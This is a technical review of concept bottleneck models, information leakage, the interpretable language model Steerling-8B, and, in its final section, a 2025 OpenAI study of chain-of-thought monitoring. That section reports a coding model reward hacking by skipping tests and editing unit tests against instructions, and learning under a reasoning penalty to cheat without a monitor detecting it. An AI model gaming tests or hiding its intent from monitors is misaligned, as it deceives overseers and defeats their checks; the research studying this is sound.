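Koh and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2020, and the idea has since spread to language models such as Steerling-8B. One network, $g$, takes an image $x$ and gives each concept on a fixed list, such as "curved beak" or "red wing", a score between 0 and 1. A second and usually much simpler network, $f$, receives only those scores and calculates the label. In outline, training minimizes

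$$L = L_{\text{label}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concepts}}\big(g(x),\, c\big)$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $c$ is a list of 0s and 1s marking which concepts are present. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the concept scores matter. At $\lambda = 0$ the model is an ordinary classifier, and nothing ties its scores to their names.

Minimizing both losses at once is called joint training. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) also describes two alternatives. In sequential training, developers train $g$ on the concepts alone and then train $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces. In independent training, they train $f$ on the true concepts instead.

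The design is attractive because a person can inspect and correct the scores. Suppose a model misclassifies a gull as an albatross and gives "hooked beak" a score of 0.9. A birdwatcher who sees that the beak is straight changes the score to 0, and $f$ recalculates the species. The correction helps only if $f$ has learned to use the score as information about the beak.

Most tests use CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one online worker marked 312 attributes as present or absent and recorded how certain they were of each judgement. The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts.

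Koh and colleagues cut the 312 attributes to 112 and replaced the workers' judgements with a majority vote within each species. If most photographs of a species are marked "yellow wing", every photograph of that species gets that label, including one that shows only the bird's head.

### Odd and even digits

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues of leakage, the extra information about the answer that concept scores can carry. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a 3" and "is a 4". Mahinpei and colleagues removed every 3 and 4 from the training and test images.

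Neither concept now applied to any image. Four of the remaining digits are odd and four are even, so a model that used only the concepts should have been right about half the time. The actual model was right about 69% of the time.

The model could do this because its scores were decimals. It learned to give every image scores close to 0, but they still varied slightly with the shape of the digit. Suppose a typical 9 gets 0.03 for "is a 4" and a typical 0 gets 0.0001. Neither digit is a 4, so the concept loss is tiny for both, but $f$ can learn that 0.03 usually means an odd digit.

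When Lockhart and colleagues ran their own version, accuracy was 67% with unrounded scores and about 50% when they rounded every score to 0 or 1. With the 3s and 4s left in, accuracy was 64% with unrounded scores and 60% with rounded ones. A model would get 60% by knowing the answer for a fifth of the digits and guessing the rest.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information. $I(a, b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$, and $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label to begin with. For a concept with true value $c_i$ and score $\hat c_i$, the leakage is

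$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{\max\{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y),\ 0\}}{H(y)}.$$

This measure is positive when the score reveals more about the label than the true concept does. A companion measure compares how much the scores reveal about one another with how much the true concepts do.

In the digit experiment the true concepts never vary, so they reveal nothing about the label, and whatever the scores reveal is leakage. Odd or even is one bit of uncertainty. To reach 69% accuracy, the two scores together must carry at least

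$$1 + 0.69\log_2 0.69 + 0.31\log_2 0.31 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}.$$

This doesn't show up in concept accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of coloured shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the labels. The researchers then replaced every concept score with the true 0 or 1. The first model did as well as the true concepts allow, but the second fell 67 percentage points short because it had learned to rely on the scores' fractional values.

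Across eight test settings, the leakage measure's correlation with this kind of damage ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, and it was 0.72 on CUB. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the models' design. The concept loss requires each score to encode its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information, so in the worst case a score could encode the entire image and still satisfy the loss. The label loss rewards any extra information that helps predict the label.

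Their remedy is a third term,

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2,$$

where $z_j$ is the raw number behind the score for concept $j$, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. All images that share a concept must then have nearly the same $z_j$, which leaves little room for other information. The method also adds random noise to $z_j$ during training, so that $f$ can't rely on small differences.

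On one set of images, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that gave little information about it. An ordinary concept bottleneck model still scored 99.9%. With a strong penalty it scored 24.9%, and concept accuracy was 100% in both cases. About three quarters of the original model's correct answers therefore depended on leaked information.

On CUB, the strongest penalty lowered species accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, and concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%. The small drop in species accuracy may mean that models trained on birds leak little. It may also be small because the penalty pulls each score towards its training label, so it can't remove information about the species that the labels themselves contain.

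### What the bird concepts can support

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested how much of these models' accuracy the concepts alone could explain. They gave several classifiers the online workers' marks for each photograph, without the photograph. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model.

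The 37.5% is not a strict limit, because the workers made mistakes and could answer only yes or no, whereas a network that processes the image might detect that a wing is slightly yellow. The gap of 35 points still needs an explanation.

The majority vote is part of the explanation. The voted labels agree with the workers' marks on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that the vote had removed, for example because males and females of the species look different. In the rest, the vote assigned a feature that the worker did not see, often because the bird's pose hid it.

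A model that described each bird exactly as the worker did would therefore score 82% on concept accuracy. The models in the audit scored about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the models predict what is typical of the species, whether or not the photograph shows it. Some of the gap might arise because the models describe photographs more accurately than hurried workers do. But careless marking is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because agreement rises only to 84% among the marks that workers were most certain about.

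In terms of the two-cost model, the majority vote made cosmetic change very easy. A network that recognizes the species can output that species' standard list of concepts and score 100% on the concept loss without examining individual features such as the beak.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

Some models can bypass the scores. In a concept embedding model, each concept has a list of numbers as well as a score, and $f$ uses the lists. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the scores alone. Its accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 76.9% for the model itself and 75.0% for a classifier trained on the lists. The scores that a person can inspect therefore leave out some of what determines the answer. With the workers' marks as training labels, the gap in accuracy between the model and the classifier trained on its scores grew from 7 points to 15.

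In the standard model, which has no such lists, the scores alone gave 69.0% accuracy, close to the model's own. Rounding them to 0 or 1 lowered this only to 68.5%. Rounding had removed the leak in the digit experiment, but each bird species has its own pattern of 0s and 1s, so rounded scores can still identify it.

This also limits what the leakage measure can detect. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) applied it to several models on CUB and found almost no leakage in those that use rounded scores, although these models named the species correctly 72–73% of the time. The measure compares a score with its concept label, so if the label already reflects the species' standard list, a score that copies the label contains no extra information to detect.

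Other tests in *CBM-Bench* gave less favourable results. On synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another, the models detected the new attribute only 28–34% of the time, which is worse than chance. Alshami and colleagues suggest that the models had memorized the lists of concepts for particular species.

Saralajew and colleagues restricted how much of the image each concept detector could use, to find out how species information enters the scores. They trained networks to predict only the concepts, with no loss on the species label. In the restricted networks, each score came from the one small patch of the 224-pixel-wide image that best matched the concept.

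| What a detector can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information evidently came from outside any one patch of 33 pixels. A detector for "yellow wing" should not need the rest of the bird, so this looks like leakage. Leakage does not explain all of the loss, however, because a small patch can miss a shape or a pattern, and concept accuracy fell too. The restricted networks also differ from the unrestricted one in ways other than patch size.

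The 43% is close to the figure the workers' marks support, but the two come from different labels. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel network on the workers' marks, its scores supported only 25%.

Adding the label loss to the 33-pixel network raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. Training for better answers made the explanations worse, even though the network could use only those explanations to predict the species.

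### Blurring the wing

An accurate concept score may still come from the wrong part of the bird. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept names and recorded how far the concept's score fell. They compared this drop with the drop from blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

In the 33-pixel network, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than blurring a random area did. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the score fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area and 0.003 more than for an unrelated part. Although the score barely changed, the blurring was strong enough to change the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

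The small patches also let the researchers trace each score to a place on the bird. They checked how often the highest-scoring patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part the concept names.

| Part named by the concept | Trained on the majority vote | Trained on the workers' marks |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

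With the majority vote, which gives every photograph of a species the same concept labels, the network used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. The head is the best guide to the species, so it is also the best guide to the label for "yellow wing". Consistent with this, concepts about the head lost 0.755 when the researchers blurred the head, but concepts about other parts lost only 0.135 when they blurred those parts.

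Training the same network on the workers' marks shifted its attention towards the named parts, so better labels for the explanation changed the computation. Tails and legs remained a problem because they are small and the network can locate them only roughly.

These results matter when a person corrects the model's concept scores. If the score for "yellow wing" depends on the bird's head, $f$ learns to use that score as evidence of the species. A person who changes the score after looking at the wing gives $f$ a different kind of information from what it was trained to use. This is an inference, because Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections.

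### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a defect. Concept lists are expensive to compile, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that must recognize reptiles without a concept for scales can be accurate only if information about scales gets through some other way. People also tend to prefer an accurate model to an interpretable one, so they may not use a model that prevents leakage.

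The paper defines a harmless kind of leakage. Let $X$ be the image, $Y$ the label, $C$ the true concepts, $\hat C$ their scores and $Z$ any other numbers that $f$ receives. In a model that keeps $Z$ separate from the scores, two conditions must hold:

$$I(Y; Z \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C), \qquad I(Y; \hat C_i \mid Z, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

The bar means "given", and $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. The left condition, sufficiency, requires $Z$ to contain everything relevant that the concepts lack. The right condition, localization, requires the information a concept carries about the label to stay in that concept's score, where a person can change it.

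Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, $L_{\text{int}}$, to train $f$ to make good use of corrections. The loss measures the error in the label after every concept score is replaced with its true value.

The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A leaky model with 500 extra, unnamed numbers scored 73.3%, while a strict model without them scored 47.6%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model gained more from corrections. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, several leaky models barely benefited from corrections.

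The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in $f$. The leaky and strict models shared 4.3 of the five on average, and two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5. For a leaky model trained without $L_{\text{int}}$, the overlap was 2.0.

Based on this evidence, the paper argues that most claims about leakage making models less interpretable are unfalsifiable. Critics rarely define interpretability in a measurable way, and a well-trained leaky model does as well as a strict one on the usual measures. Even a partial explanation is useful, and a strict model can't fully explain the task either if the concept list is incomplete.

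### The defence against the evidence

The argument about incomplete lists still holds after the audit. Saralajew and colleagues accept it, and their 37.5% figure shows how incomplete the bird concepts are. Espinosa Zarlenga nevertheless describes the full list of 112 concepts as complete, because each species has its own pattern of concepts. That is true of the majority vote, which works as a lookup table, but not of what people could see in the photographs.

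The difference also casts doubt on the strict model as a standard of comparison. It scored 47.6% with 22 concepts, while predicting species from the workers' marks for all 112 gives only 37.5%. Errors in the marks may explain some of this, but the strict model was probably also using cues to the species. If so, a leaky model's resemblance to it is weak evidence that the leaky model is interpretable.

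It is fair to call the criticism of leaky models unfalsifiable when critics only assert that the models are hard to interpret. But the claim that a score for "yellow wing" should depend on the wing can be tested by blurring the wing, and the concept embedding model could have passed that test but did not. Espinosa Zarlenga cites this model as one that is leaky but easy to correct. The audited version was trained with random corrections, which the paper credits for making the model easy to correct. A model can therefore be easy to correct even when its scores barely depend on the bird.

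The measures in the defence could not have revealed this problem. The overlap in weights shows how $f$ uses the scores, but not what determines them. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that leakage may encourage shortcuts, but sets them aside as a general problem of neural networks. The audit partly supports treating shortcuts and leakage separately, because the 33-pixel network used the head as a shortcut even though it could not bypass its scores. Removing leakage would therefore not be enough to make a model use the right part of the bird.

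Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, later found a gap in the definition of harmless leakage. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), they proved that correcting a concept can do unlimited harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

Correcting a wrong score can make the model name the wrong species. Suppose two equally common species differ only in that one has a curved beak. The model's score for a curved beak is wrong in 10% of photographs, and an extra number equals 1 in exactly those photographs. Then $f$ can learn to name the right species every time by reversing the score whenever the extra number is 1. If a person corrects a wrong score, the extra number is still 1, so $f$ reverses the corrected score and names the wrong species. Every correction of a wrong score therefore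 causes an error, even though both conditions hold exactly.

$L_{\text{int}}$ would discourage this habit, because it trains $f$ on corrected scores. But it covers only the case where every concept has been corrected, and a real user might check three out of fifty. Verghese and colleagues trained models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 helped on average, but in 91.2% of the sequences the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections.

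They then added a loss that penalizes any single correction that makes the answer worse. The share of correction sequences containing such a correction fell to 51.4%, and the average size of the worst setback fell by 93%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The setbacks were small even before this change, so a user might not have noticed many of them.

The new loss trains $f$ and the extra numbers to handle corrections. By design, it does not train the concept scores, so it does not push the "curved beak" score to depend on the beak.

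## Steerling-8B, a language model trained to attribute its outputs to concepts

The bird classifiers used 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. Guide Labs, which builds interpretable AI models, has applied a similar design to a language model with 8 billion parameters. Steerling-8B chooses among about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and attributes each choice partly to a list of more than 33,000 concepts. Guide Labs announced the base model in February (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built and tested it. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026), written outside the company, calls it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

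### Labelling a trillion tokens

People could not have labelled so much text by hand, so Guide Labs built an automated system called Atlas. It split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, or chunks, and a language model tagged each one, producing about 14 million different tags. Atlas then grouped similar tags, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident", discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. A language model named the remaining groups, which became the 33,732 concepts. Finally, a smaller network learned to assign the concepts and labelled about 11 billion chunks.

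A language model can give a plausible name to a group of tags that has no real theme. To check for this, Madsen and colleagues listed the words unusually common in the chunks with a given label. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from these words alone. In 55% of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% that they did not. Eight people then rated names for 34 of the concepts without knowing their source. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the names of similar but different concepts.

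This is good evidence for the names, but it does not test Steerling-8B. The words came from the labelled text, so the results would have been the same even if the model had learned nothing about the concepts. The labels are also fairly loose. A language model rated their relevance to new chunks at an average of 2.94 out of 5.

### The concept module and its losses

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that training hides some of the tokens in a text and the model learns to fill them in. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens. For each blank, its layers produce a list of numbers $h$, called the hidden state. An ordinary language model multiplies $h$ by a list of weights $W_y$ to get a score for each possible token $y$, and a higher score means a higher probability. Guide Labs inserted a concept module just before this step, which rewrites the hidden state as a sum:

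$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Each known concept $i$ has a direction $K_i$, a list of numbers as long as $h$, and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1, which the module calculates from $h$. About 100,000 unknown concepts work the same way, with activations $u_j$ and directions $U_j$, but they have no labels and the model learns them during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is the part of $h$ that the concepts don't account for.

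The training loss has four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{language}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{independence}}.$$

The language loss is low when the model gives the hidden tokens high probabilities.

The concept loss compares the activations with Atlas's labels. A label shows that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but doesn't identify the token, so the module first calculates the probability that the concept occurs at least once, $1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$, where $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at hidden token $t$. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a probability of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.64$.

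The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply the part of $h$ that the correct known concepts leave out, which shrinks the residual. The independence loss penalizes correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that the unknown concepts don't duplicate the known ones.

Guide Labs also guarded against leakage by often replacing the module's activations with the true labels during the main training run. If the output layer always receives the module's own activations, the language loss can push extra information into them. The developers phased out this safeguard over the last 150 billion tokens of training, a stage called mid-training, because no labels are available when people use the model.

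### Splitting a token's score

Multiplying each part of the sum by $W_y$ splits the token's score in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (3, 1)$, and the token "rent" has weights $W = (2, 1)$. The token's score is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 7$.

| Part | Activation | Direction | Contribution to "rent" |
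|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenancy law | 0.9 | (2, 1) | 4.5 |
| Known: cooking | 0.1 | (−1, 1) | −0.1 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 | (2, −0.4) | 1.8 |
| Residual | – | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.8 |
| Total | | | 7.0 |

Setting the tenancy activation to 0 while leaving the other parts unchanged lowers the score by exactly 4.5. Few explanation methods can predict the effect of a change so precisely.

However, the total would be right whatever the directions were, because the residual is defined as the remainder. If the tenancy direction were (−1, 3), its contribution would be 0.9, the residual's would be 4.4, and the total would still be 7. Anyone could use random directions to split an ordinary language model's scores this way. The algebra doesn't guarantee that the residual is small or that the activations are tied to their labels, so training has to ensure both.

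Concepts can also leak, meaning that a concept's direction carries information its label doesn't describe. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a "sports" direction also carries information about gender, so its label is misleading even though its calculated contribution is correct.

The split also does not show how the model arrived at $h$. The module calculates the activations after all the other layers have run. Those layers could produce a hidden state that leads to "rent" for a reason unrelated to tenancy, and the module could still classify that state as being about tenancy. The bird networks did something similar when they used the head to predict the colour of the wing. Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability as a guarantee about particular questions, and say it does not make the whole model understandable.

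A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that this kind of training could make a model "appear interpretable without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect". The objection is wrong about the last step, where changing an activation changes the score, but it is reasonable for the layers before the module.

### How much the concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a score by adding the absolute sizes of the known and unknown parts and dividing by the total including the residual. In the example above, the share is $(4.4 + 1.8)/7.0$, or 89%. Steerling-8B's average share was 87.6% after mid-training.

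The share attributed to concepts includes both named and unnamed ones, so it could be high even if the named concepts contributed little. Opposing contributions can also inflate it. If named concepts contributed +50, unnamed concepts −49 and the residual +1, the share would be 99%, even though the residual would supply half of the final score of 2.

Removing the residual is a more direct test. Guide Labs found that this only slightly affected several benchmarks, which suggests that the named and unnamed concepts together supply most of what the model needs for those tasks. But the residual is still useful. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) had described a design without one, but Madsen and colleagues later compared the two designs in smaller models and kept the residual because performance was clearly worse without it.

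The module detects known concepts well, with an AUC of 96.2% on new text, where guessing would give 50%. The concept loss of 0.002 is close to what a module could get by ignoring the text. Atlas assigns roughly eight concepts to a chunk, so giving all 33,732 concepts the same small probability would produce a loss of about 0.0023.

The tokens whose scores each direction raises most give better evidence of what the direction means. A language model rated how well these tokens matched the concept's label, and the average rating after the main training run was 3.73 out of 5. None of the four losses trains this match directly, so the rating is probably not just a result of training on the measure. The ratings show that many directions raise the scores of suitable words, but not that the model relied on the concepts when choosing words.

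### Steering

Steering means adding a concept's direction to the hidden states while the model generates text. Guide Labs does this in several of the layers before the concept module. If the concept's label is accurate, the text should shift toward that concept.

Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model scored each text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

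| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Steering introduced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but produced worse writing. In an earlier company test with 100 concepts, reported in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.63 to 1.37.

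The averages do not show that, after the main training run, about a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added those concepts' directions to the earlier layers. The layers evidently did not treat these directions as signs of the concepts. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the model never having encountered such additions in training.

They therefore trained the model to respond to concept directions added to its hidden states. They did this during four short phases of mid-training, using two extra losses. One trained the module to activate the added concept, and the other trained the model to give high probability to words typical of that concept.

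Training a model on steering complicates the use of steering as a test of faithfulness. Madsen and colleagues argue that a test is valid only if the model has been trained on the kind of change the test makes, because otherwise the result may reflect the unfamiliarity of the input. But after such training, a good result may show only that the model has learned to respond when someone adds a direction. The concept may still have no effect when the model writes normally.

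A comparison of two shorter training runs suggests that the extra losses were not the main reason steering worked. Adding them raised the concept score only from 1.21 to 1.24. They improved quality more, from 0.99 to 1.14.

Even if the model had not been specially trained, successful steering would be limited evidence about how it normally selects its output. Adding a direction raises the scores of the associated words through the output layer, whatever the earlier layers usually do. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) also shows that one direction can steer ordinary language models towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. A direction that produces text about tenancy at one strength may therefore have a different effect at another.

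### Scale and performance

Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using compute that varied about a thousandfold. As compute grew, the module matched its labels better, the known and unknown parts became less correlated, the concepts' share of the scores rose, and the directions matched their names better. This held for both diffusion models and models that predict the next token.

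The trends predicted some of Steerling-8B's results well. Based on compute alone, they predicted that the concepts' share would be 91.5%, slightly above the actual 87.6%. They also predicted an independence loss of 2.16. The actual loss was 1.55, which Madsen and colleagues present as better than expected. But a second formula, which treats model size and the amount of text separately and fits the small models more closely, predicted 0.62, so by that standard the known and unknown concepts overlapped much more than expected.

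Training the model to follow instructions then raised the independence loss to 2.86, while the concepts' share rose to 89.3%. A larger share therefore does not mean that the known and unknown concepts are better separated.

The loss in performance depends on which models Steerling-8B is compared with. The base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, all from 2023 to early 2025 and trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8%. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA 2 7B, at 48.2%, but was well behind OLMo 2 7B, at 67.3%. The gap in averages was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

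These models also differ in their training data and methods, so the gap does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance. Comparing models that differ only in the concept module is fairer. Ismail and colleagues found that such pairs had almost the same accuracy on five benchmarks at each of three sizes. Madsen and colleagues similarly describe the reduction as a small offset that does not grow with scale. At 8 billion parameters, this claim is extrapolated from smaller models, and the module distorts the smallest of them, where it makes up about 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

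### Looking for a reporting effect

If Steerling-8B showed a reporting effect, its activations would match their labels, but its other layers would choose tokens much as they would have without the concept loss. Such a model could still score well on all four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues track.

Other tests would reveal more. One could write pairs of passages that differ only in whether a concept is present, and check whether its activation follows the concept or the surrounding vocabulary, much like blurring the bird's wing. Replacing the activations with the true labels in the finished model, as Parisini and colleagues did, would show how much the output layer relies on leaked information. The researchers could also remove the concepts that contributed most to a passage and check whether the new text changes as one would expect from their labels. Nguyen demonstrates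 removal with a prompt about a landlord who keeps a deposit, but the scores in that test are for adding concepts.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this sort outside Guide Labs. They gave messages from patients to the February model and checked whether it recognized medical dangers. It caught 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor. For each case, the researchers changed the module's activations for the 20 concepts most associated with that type of danger.

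Setting these activations to high values taken from cases the model had caught corrected 19 of the 85 misses but made 24 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Setting them to zero had almost the same effect, correcting 17 misses and making 25 correct answers wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, and the difference between the chosen and the random concepts was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts have little influence on the output, and note that 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01.

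That last figure is weak evidence, because 0.08% of 33,732 concepts is about 27, and a short message is unlikely to involve many more. The chosen concepts had an average activation of only about 0.05, so setting them to zero was a small change.

Chance may also explain much of the result. The model's original answers were random samples, so a second run would have differed even without steering. If each new answer had a 36% chance of catching the danger, as the original answers did, the second run would correct about 36% of the misses and spoil about 64% of the correct answers. Steering with random concepts corrected 31% of the misses and spoiled 62% of the correct answers.

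The task was also a poor fit for the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. It flagged 35% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones, so changing its concepts could hardly have revealed medical judgement it did not have. The test is evidence against the idea that a user can correct this model's mistakes by adjusting the relevant concepts, but it does not show whether the concepts influence the model on tasks it can do.

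## OpenAI's 2025 experiment with penalties on written reasoning

Unlike Steerling-8B, which explains each token with numbers, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought in ordinary sentences before it answers, and a developer can score those sentences as easily as the answer. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that when OpenAI trained a coding model with penalties on its written reasoning, the model cheated less, but a monitor reading that reasoning could no longer detect the cheating that remained.

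### How reinforcement learning shapes the reasoning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Given a problem $x$, the model writes a chain of thought $z$ and then an output $y$. A program assigns a reward $R$, such as 1 if the model's code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training then makes whatever the model wrote in high-reward attempts more likely. In the simplest version, called REINFORCE, the parameters $\theta$ move on average in the direction

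$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x, z)\big)\Big].$$

The term with $p(z \mid x)$ makes the reasoning more likely, and the term with $p(y \mid x, z)$ makes the output more likely given that reasoning. The same reward multiplies both, so training changes the reasoning even when the reward depends only on the output. If a model solves a problem in eight of ten attempts after working through a small example, and in three of ten without one, training will make it write out small examples more often.

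The written reasoning is part of the computation because the model chooses each new token based on the text it has already written, so it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Baker and colleagues argue that the most useful reasoning is likely to be in ordinary language, since models first learn from human writing. Writing down an intention also makes the model more likely to act on it. For example, a model that has just written that it might skip some tests is more likely to skip them than to write a proper solution.

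A chain of thought can accurately explain a model's answer without helping to produce it, and the reverse is also possible. Baker and colleagues describe a model that finishes its reasoning in its activations, then writes an accurate account of it. Editing that account would not change the answer. Another model might do half its reasoning in the text and half in its activations. Editing the text would then change the answer, but would not reveal how much of the reasoning the text leaves out. For Baker and colleagues' purposes, monitorability matters more than faithfulness.

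### A second model that reads the reasoning

OpenAI first used a monitor only to observe a model during training. The model was related to o1 and o3-mini, OpenAI's most capable at the time, and the monitor was GPT-4o, an older model prompted to look for reward hacking. The model in training had to edit a collection of code until it passed a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works.

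Two hacks spread to nearly all the tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. The researchers could find both with a simple text search, so they could check how many instances the monitor had caught. The monitor caught 95% when it had the model's reasoning and actions, and 60% when it had only the actions. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, caught 12% even with the reasoning.

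Since the reasoning gave so much away, the researchers asked whether training against suspect reasoning would also prevent the hacks.

### Training with and without the penalty

Baker and colleagues trained a less capable model on the same kind of coding task. They made cheating easy by letting the model edit the unit tests, though they instructed it not to. An attempt counted as cheating if the code passed all the tests as edited but failed at least one of the original tests. This measure does not depend on the chain of thought, so the researchers could use it to check whether the model's behaviour and explanations changed together.

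In the baseline run, the reward required only that the code pass the tests. In the other run, it also required that GPT-4o find nothing suspect in the reasoning. The researchers showed GPT-4o the reasoning but not the code edits, because they wanted to study pressure on the reasoning alone.

| | Baseline | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions without cheating | Fewer | More throughout training |
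| Cheating | Rose steadily | Lower, but still substantial |
| Share of cheating the monitor caught | Nearly all by halfway through training | Fell to almost none |

The penalty led the model to solve more problems properly and cheat less. It also greatly changed what the model disclosed in its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) states that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour.

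The gain was clearest early in training. Baker and colleagues gave each model up to 32 attempts at a problem and kept the first one that the monitor accepted, so the baseline model also benefited from the monitor without being trained against it. At first, the penalized model produced more genuine solutions than the baseline and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating that the monitor accepted began to rise quickly for the penalized model, while it stayed low for the baseline.

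By the middle of training, the baseline model often used up all 32 attempts without producing one the monitor would accept. That is inconvenient, but it lets a developer see that something is wrong. The penalized model could always produce an attempt the monitor would accept, but some of these attempts were cheating and the monitor did not flag them.

The researchers counted only edits to the tests as cheating, so a model that wrote the expected answers directly into its code would count as honest. They inspected attempts and found that editing the tests was the easiest exploit to learn, so the measure probably captured most of the cheating. But if the penalty pushed the model towards other exploits, the real improvement was smaller than it appears.

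The loss of detection also applies to a monitor that was given only the reasoning. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that cheating this simple could succeed only because the monitor was not given the actions. They expect complex hacks to be harder to carry out without reasoning about them in writing.

### Why the penalty reaches the text first

OpenAI describes the penalized model as having learned to "hide its intent", though this could have happened without the model planning to conceal anything. The penalty lowers the reward when the reasoning states an intention to cheat, but cheating still earns the full reward when the reasoning doesn't mention that intention. Training makes this unstated cheating more common because it scores better.

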